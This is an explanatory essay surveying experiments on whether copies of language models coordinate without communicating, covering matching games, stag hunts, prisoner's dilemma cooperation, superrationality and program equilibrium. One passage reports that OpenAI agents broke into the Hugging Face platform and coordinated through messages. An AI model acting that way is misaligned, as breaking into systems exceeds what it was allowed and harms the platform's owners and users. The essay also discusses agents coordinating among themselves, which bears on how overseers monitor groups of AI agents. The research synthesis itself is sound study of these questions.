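Ballestero and colleagues adapted this experiment for 16 language models and 301 people. They asked 12 open questions, such as "name a city" or "name a colour". Some participants could give any valid answer, some earned a reward for matching a partner's answer, and some for giving a different one. Each model answered every question 50 times under each condition, in separate conversations.

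| Agreement rate | No incentive | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-model pairs | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Cross-model pairs | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Pairs of people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

The reward for matching raised the agreement rate by similar amounts: 14 points for same-model pairs, 16 for cross-model pairs and 17 for people. Most of the models' advantage therefore comes from their answers already being alike when they had no reason to match, which fits the earlier studies of similar outputs.

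Still, habit can't be the whole explanation, because the models' answers changed when they were rewarded for matching. When they could name any positive number, they most often chose 7, and chose 1 only 5.8% of the time. When rewarded for matching, they chose 1 in 78.8% of cases. A model that expected its partner to follow the usual habit would have said 7. The letter E also rose, from fifth place to first, perhaps because it is the most common letter in English text. But there is a good rule for choosing either E or A, and the models split between them, with 50% of answers going to E and 46% to A. Among people, 73% chose A.

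Results also varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched itself 61% of the time with no incentive, 85% when matching was rewarded and 12% when differing was rewarded. Gemma 3 27B matched itself 92% or 93% of the time in all three conditions, as it would if it answered purely from habit. Claude 4 Sonnet matched itself less often when matching was rewarded (79%) than when it was not (89%), and the rates for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 also fell by a few percentage points. These three models wrote almost no reasoning when they could answer freely and much more when matching was rewarded, so deliberation may have disrupted a habit that already led them to match. However, Llama 3.3 also switched to written reasoning, and its agreement rate rose.

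Only the prompts that offered a reward told the models to think thoroughly, so the rise from 58% to 72% may partly reflect extra thinking rather than the reward. The comparison between 72% and 27% avoids this problem because those prompts differed only in whether the game rewarded matching or differing answers. Most of the models clearly responded to what the game rewarded. Ballestero and colleagues collected the data in November 2025, so the models were older than today's best.

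### Why copies struggle to differ

Two deterministic copies given the same prompt produce the same answer, so they always succeed when the task is to match and always fail when it is to differ. Real models have some randomness, but many instances that were asked to differ chose something obscure, and copies tend to choose the same obscure things. When models had to name a city that their partner would not name, 17% of the answers were Ulaanbaatar.

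Models trying to give different answers do better when they choose at random. When Ballestero and colleagues had instances list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, same-model pairs agreed only 12% of the time. The models could therefore have differed more often than they did without this method. Raising the temperature to make answers more random did not fully solve the problem, because the models were still worse at differing than people, even at the highest settings they could use.

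Different contexts can also reduce matching without helping much when agents need to differ. In another set of runs, Ballestero and colleagues gave each instance the age, job, education and other details of a human participant. Across all pairs of models, these personas lowered agreement when matching was rewarded but did not improve results when differing was rewarded. Agents that work for different owners will usually have different details in their contexts, so the 72% for same-model pairs may be too high for them.

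### Does it help to know that the partner is a copy?

In the main experiment, Ballestero and colleagues told each model that its partner was another language model. They then changed this line of the prompt to describe the partner as an identical copy or as a person, and measured how often instances of the same model agreed.

| Description of the partner | Change when matching paid | Change when differing paid |
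|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | +1.7 points | −2.0 points |
| Another person | +0.9 points | +1.2 points |

None of these average changes was statistically significant. The models did mention the new description in their written reasoning. When told that the partner was a copy, they more often looked for a uniquely distinctive answer and less often tried to guess the partner's habits, but they mostly gave the same answers as before. The clearest exception was models without built-in reasoning, which became noticeably better at giving a different answer from the partner when told it was a copy.

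Copies of a model therefore matched well because they were copies, and whether the prompt told them so made little difference. However, every version of the prompt described the partner in some way, so the experiment can't show what models would do without any information about their partner.

### When different things stand out

Aharon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from an experiment that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues had run with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main comparison pooled the answers of seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When the task was to match answers, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones.

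The human lead depends on which models are pooled. Aharon and colleagues write that people outscored even models from a single family on the Nottingham questions, but their own table shows an exception. On their scale, random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement on a five-option question scores 5. Three large Llama models together scored 2.50 on the Nottingham questions, compared with 2.18 for people and 2.14 for two large Qwen models. The group that pooled different families did worse, probably in part because models from different families tended to choose different options.

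The models went wrong on several individual questions. When people had to match on a time of the week, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. When the options were prizes, people chose money and scored 4.33. The models often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.8 they scored when they were free to pick anything. Most people who had to guess a partner's choice from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 said 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime in the list.

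On another question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever place was listed first. Models often explained such choices by saying that another language model would probably do the same. This rule works only if both instances can count on seeing the list in the same order. Aharon and colleagues shuffled the options between runs, so two instances could follow the rule and choose different places. Shared training can't assure the instances that their lists match, because the order depends on each instance's context.

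When Aharon and colleagues ran two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss model with low, medium and high reasoning effort, more reasoning did not consistently improve matching and sometimes made it worse. After long deliberation, the models often chose the first option anyway. In one variant, the prompt asked the model to think like someone from Nottingham. With high reasoning effort, the larger model often chose the year 1978 because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. That would not have matched a human partner who simply chose 2000. This test covered only one family of models, but Ballestero and colleagues similarly found that reasoning models were about as good at matching as non-reasoning models.

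Most models benefited from the Nottingham prompt. The score on the question about times of the week rose to 4.74 because the models now chose Saturday night almost every time. The prompt gave all the instances the same extra context, which helped more than extra reasoning did.

Focal points can also help when interests partly conflict. Aharon and colleagues used a board game in which two players separately decide who should get each of several disks. If they agree, the player they chose gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. An obvious rule is to give each disk to the nearest player, and GPT-oss behaved much like a player following this rule. When it played against the recorded choices of people, the two sides earned about 61 points in total, compared with about 51 for two people. Two players who each claimed everything would have lost about 42.

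### Copies that can see the payoffs

Choosing B in the two-instance game is risky, unlike naming the same city. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested 13 models on a set of games that included some with this kind of risk. They told each model that its partner was running the same model, showed it the payoffs, and asked how likely it was to take each action. The instances played once and could not communicate.

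A pair scored 1 for the best joint outcome, −1 for the worst, and 0 for doing as well as a baseline Nash equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues chose the worst symmetric equilibrium as the baseline, meaning the least rewarding one in which both players follow the same strategy. In heads or tails, both players flip coins in this equilibrium.

This bar can be low, as in the two-instance game. When the state is good, the pair's total payoff is 0 in the worst symmetric equilibria and 2 in the best outcome. Suppose each instance independently chooses B 80% of the time. Both choose B in 64% of games, and only one does in 32%, so their average total is 0.64 × 2 − 0.32 × 2 = 0.64. The pair scores 0.32 and counts as beating Nash, even though one instance loses 2 in almost a third of games.

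The two frontier models did much better. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached or came close to it in four. The 11 open-weight models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, had mixed results, and the larger ones were not consistently better. In the stag hunt, which has the same structure as the two-instance game in its good state, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9. When the two instances had to take different actions, several models scored below −0.5, since copies again tended to make the same choice.

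The stag hunt results are fairly direct evidence that copies will often take a risky joint action when both can see the payoffs. The reason is less clear. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the models make use of knowing they are copies, but report no runs in which the models didn't know this. Such knowledge made little difference in the city-naming experiment, so the models in the stag hunt might have chosen the same actions without it.

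### From pairs to groups

Sinishaw and colleagues also tested two teams of two or three agents, all running the same model. With two possible actions, eight of the 11 open-weight models scored below the baseline in games where the teams had to keep their shares of each action close together. With three actions, almost every model scored below it in almost every type of game. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B kept a clearly positive score only in games where each team had to reach a target number. They left the two frontier models out of the team games because of the cost, so the low scores may reflect weak models more than a general limit on groups of copies.

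Agents in a group often need to do different things even when they share a goal. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) describes a game in which 2 to 17 players each submit a number, trying to make the sum equal a hidden target. In half of the games, the players learn after each round how far off the sum was. Suppose three players' numbers add up to 30 less than the target. They hit the target if one player adds 30 and the others change nothing, but they overshoot by 60 if all three add 30.

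Groups of people corrected about 77% of the error on average, and groups of language models corrected about 139%, so the models often swung back and forth around the target. In large groups, 19% of people kept the same number throughout a game, which left fewer players making corrections. No language model did this. Groups that mixed different models also overcorrected, so identical weights can't be the only cause. The main comparison used only older models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

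Large groups of agents have coordinated when they could communicate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July had coordinated through messages.

### Similar competence, different willingness to cooperate

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that the models differed less in how often they coordinated than in how often they cooperated. Coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, while cooperation rates, in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

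The coordination rates are weak evidence about matching without communication. Most of the games lasted several rounds, and the models could see the earlier rounds, so they could adapt to each other. The coordination category also included matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't.

The differences in cooperation are more informative. In Affonso's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Developers' pretraining text contains plenty of discussion of this game, yet their models play it very differently. Cooperation also changes between versions. It fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for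 GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash line. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each developer trains its models after pretraining, although the data can't establish the cause.

The two extreme figures are not fully comparable because Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed programs, such as one that copies its opponent's last move, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. But GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round, so the difference in opponents is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

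Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last of ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, when the other player could no longer punish it for defecting. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round. If the two played each other and behaved the same way in the last round, Claude would often cooperate while Gemini defected. Each model may have learned a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma without being able to predict how the other will play.

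These differences also make the results for copies harder to interpret. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pair beats the Nash baseline of Sinishaw and colleagues if it cooperates often enough, whatever the reason. Two copies of a model that cooperates with everyone would beat that baseline, even though their choices don't depend on whether the partner is a copy.

### Habit, reasoning or common knowledge?

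Shared habit explains why copies of a model agree so often with no incentive, and why Gemma 3 27B kept agreeing when that meant losing the reward. It doesn't explain why most models switched from choosing 7 to choosing 1 when matching was rewarded. That switch looks like the result of reasoning about the partner, and such reasoning often appears in what the models wrote.

But a model's habitual answer can depend on the question. Many texts discuss Schelling's famous experiments and which number people choose when they have to match a stranger. A model could have learned from them that 1 is a good answer to this kind of question, just as it learned that 7 is a common answer when any number will do. It could then answer 1 without reasoning about its partner.

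Better tests use situations with no stock answer. When Hayler and colleagues had models signal a cat or a dog with a light, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 interpreted the signal in opposite ways. In Rocca and colleagues' tailor-and-surgeon game, the sensible word depended on what the partner knew, and most models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro usually failed. The best models do seem to reason about their partners, but much less reliably than the 72% agreement rate might suggest.

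Common knowledge is even harder to detect in these experiments because an instance can play a matching game well without being confident about its partner's answer. If there is no penalty for a mismatch, the instance should name the answer its partner is most likely to give. For example, it should say "Paris" even if it thinks there is only a 30% chance that its partner will, as long as every other city is less likely.

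Suppose instead that the payoff was 1 for a match, −2 for a mismatch, and 0 for staying out. If its partner was certain to play, an instance that relied on the average agreement rates would expect 3 × 0.72 − 2 = 0.16 from playing with a copy of itself. With a different model, it would expect 3 × 0.53 − 2 = −0.41 and should stay out. Pairs of different models match far more often than pairs of people do, but not often enough to make playing this game worthwhile. In Anand and colleagues' mutual-fund experiment, thirty copies of one model also split between the risky and the safe action, although they had identical prompts.

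An experiment could separate knowledge of the partner from common knowledge by using a risky game like this one and changing only one line of the prompt. In some pairs, each model would be told privately that its partner was a copy. In the other pairs, each model would also be told that its partner had received the same message. If common knowledge affects the models' choices, more of the pairs given the additional information should take the risk. Neither the city-naming experiment nor the games with payoff tables included this comparison.

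### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Similar agents might be able to coordinate on B without common knowledge. Suppose the state in the two-instance game is known to be good, and an instance believes that its partner's choice will match its own with probability *s*, whichever action it chooses. If it treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's, its expected payoff from B is 3*s* − 2, which is the earlier formula with *s* in place of *q*. B is therefore better than A when *s* is above 2/3, and with *s* = 0.95 its expected payoff is 0.85. The instance only has to believe that the two of them will probably make the same choice, and doesn't need to work out what its partner believes about it.

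Causal decision theorists object that a choice should be judged only by its effects, and an instance's choice can't affect its partner's, which is made separately. Suppose a model chooses B in half of all such games, and its copies match 95% of the time. Before an instance decides, it should give its partner a 50% chance of choosing B. Choosing B would be evidence that its partner does too, but it wouldn't cause the partner to choose B, so on the causal view the instance should use the 50% figure to evaluate both actions. B then has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.5 − 2 = −0.5.

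A causal reasoner may still choose B. If it notices itself leaning towards B, it should become more confident that its copy is leaning the same way. Once this confidence passes two thirds, B is the better action by causal reasoning too. But if it starts out leaning towards A, the same process leads it to A. Causal reasoning can therefore lead to either action, while evidential reasoning leads only to B.

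The two views conflict in the prisoner's dilemma. With Affonso's payoffs, an evidential reasoner expects 3*s* from cooperating and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) from defecting, so it cooperates when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A causal reasoner defects however similar its partner is, because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the partner does.

A high agreement rate does not by itself show that *s* is high. Suppose two instances both choose A in 85% of games, both choose B in 5%, and differ in the remaining 10%, with each equally likely to be the one that chooses B. They agree 90% of the time, but when one instance chooses B, its partner also chooses B only half the time, so B has an expected payoff of −0.5. The payoff from B depends on how often the partner chooses B when the instance does, and frequent agreement on A is weak evidence of that.

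### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that if a problem is the same for everyone and has a rational answer, all perfectly rational people will find that answer. Each should therefore ask which choice would be best if everyone made it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that choice is to cooperate. Hofstadter called people who reason this way superrational.

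Superrational agents can also handle cases where they must act differently from one another. Hofstadter imagined 20 people who would win a large prize if exactly one of them sent a telegram. They can't choose the sender, but they can all use the same random rule. If each sends a telegram with probability 1/20, exactly one does so about 38% of the time. Copies that had to name different cities could likewise have picked at random instead of looking for an obscure city.

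Superrationality doesn't work if only one player follows it. Hofstadter invited 20 friends to play a prisoner's dilemma in which each person made one choice that was played against everyone else's, and 14 of them defected. A superrational player has to know that the others are superrational and that they are relying on her to be superrational too. This comes very close to requiring common knowledge of how everyone reasons. Two models may have been trained on the same explanations of superrationality, but neither can tell from this whether the other will act on them, and according to Affonso's results, many models would not.

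### Reading the other's program

Agents could also inspect each other. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies players who each submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might submit the instruction "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets a payoff of 3. A player who switched to a program that always defects would get 1, because the programs would no longer be identical and the other one would defect too.

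A causal decision theorist has no objection to this, since changing one program causes a change in what the other does. The programs also don't need beliefs about each other. But each must be able to read the other's code, and their owners must be unable to swap them afterwards. Shared training provides neither condition.

An exact match is also hard for language models to achieve. Identical weights are not enough, because an agent's behaviour depends on its context and on the random numbers used to generate its output. One private line in a shop's instructions would make its agent a different program from its rival's. The owners must still coordinate with each other, because both submitting a program that always defects is another equilibrium.

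Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proposed a less demanding version in 2023, called similarity-based cooperation. Each agent sees only a number that measures how different it is from the other agent, not the other agent's program, and can follow a rule such as "cooperate if the difference is below 0.1". An owner who made her agent more likely to defect would increase this number, and the other agent would stop cooperating. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such a number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the programs, and trained simple agents to cooperate this way.

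Shared data may make two models similar, but they also need a trustworthy measurement of how similar they are on the decision they face. Two models that both compare time to a river could still differ about when to cut a price. The two copies of GPT-3.5 that learned opposite traffic rules would probably have looked very similar on most questions. A developer could compare two instances of its own model on the relevant decision and put the result in both instances' contexts. If two rival shops use pricing agents, someone with access to both agents would have to compare them, and both agents would need a reason to trust the result.
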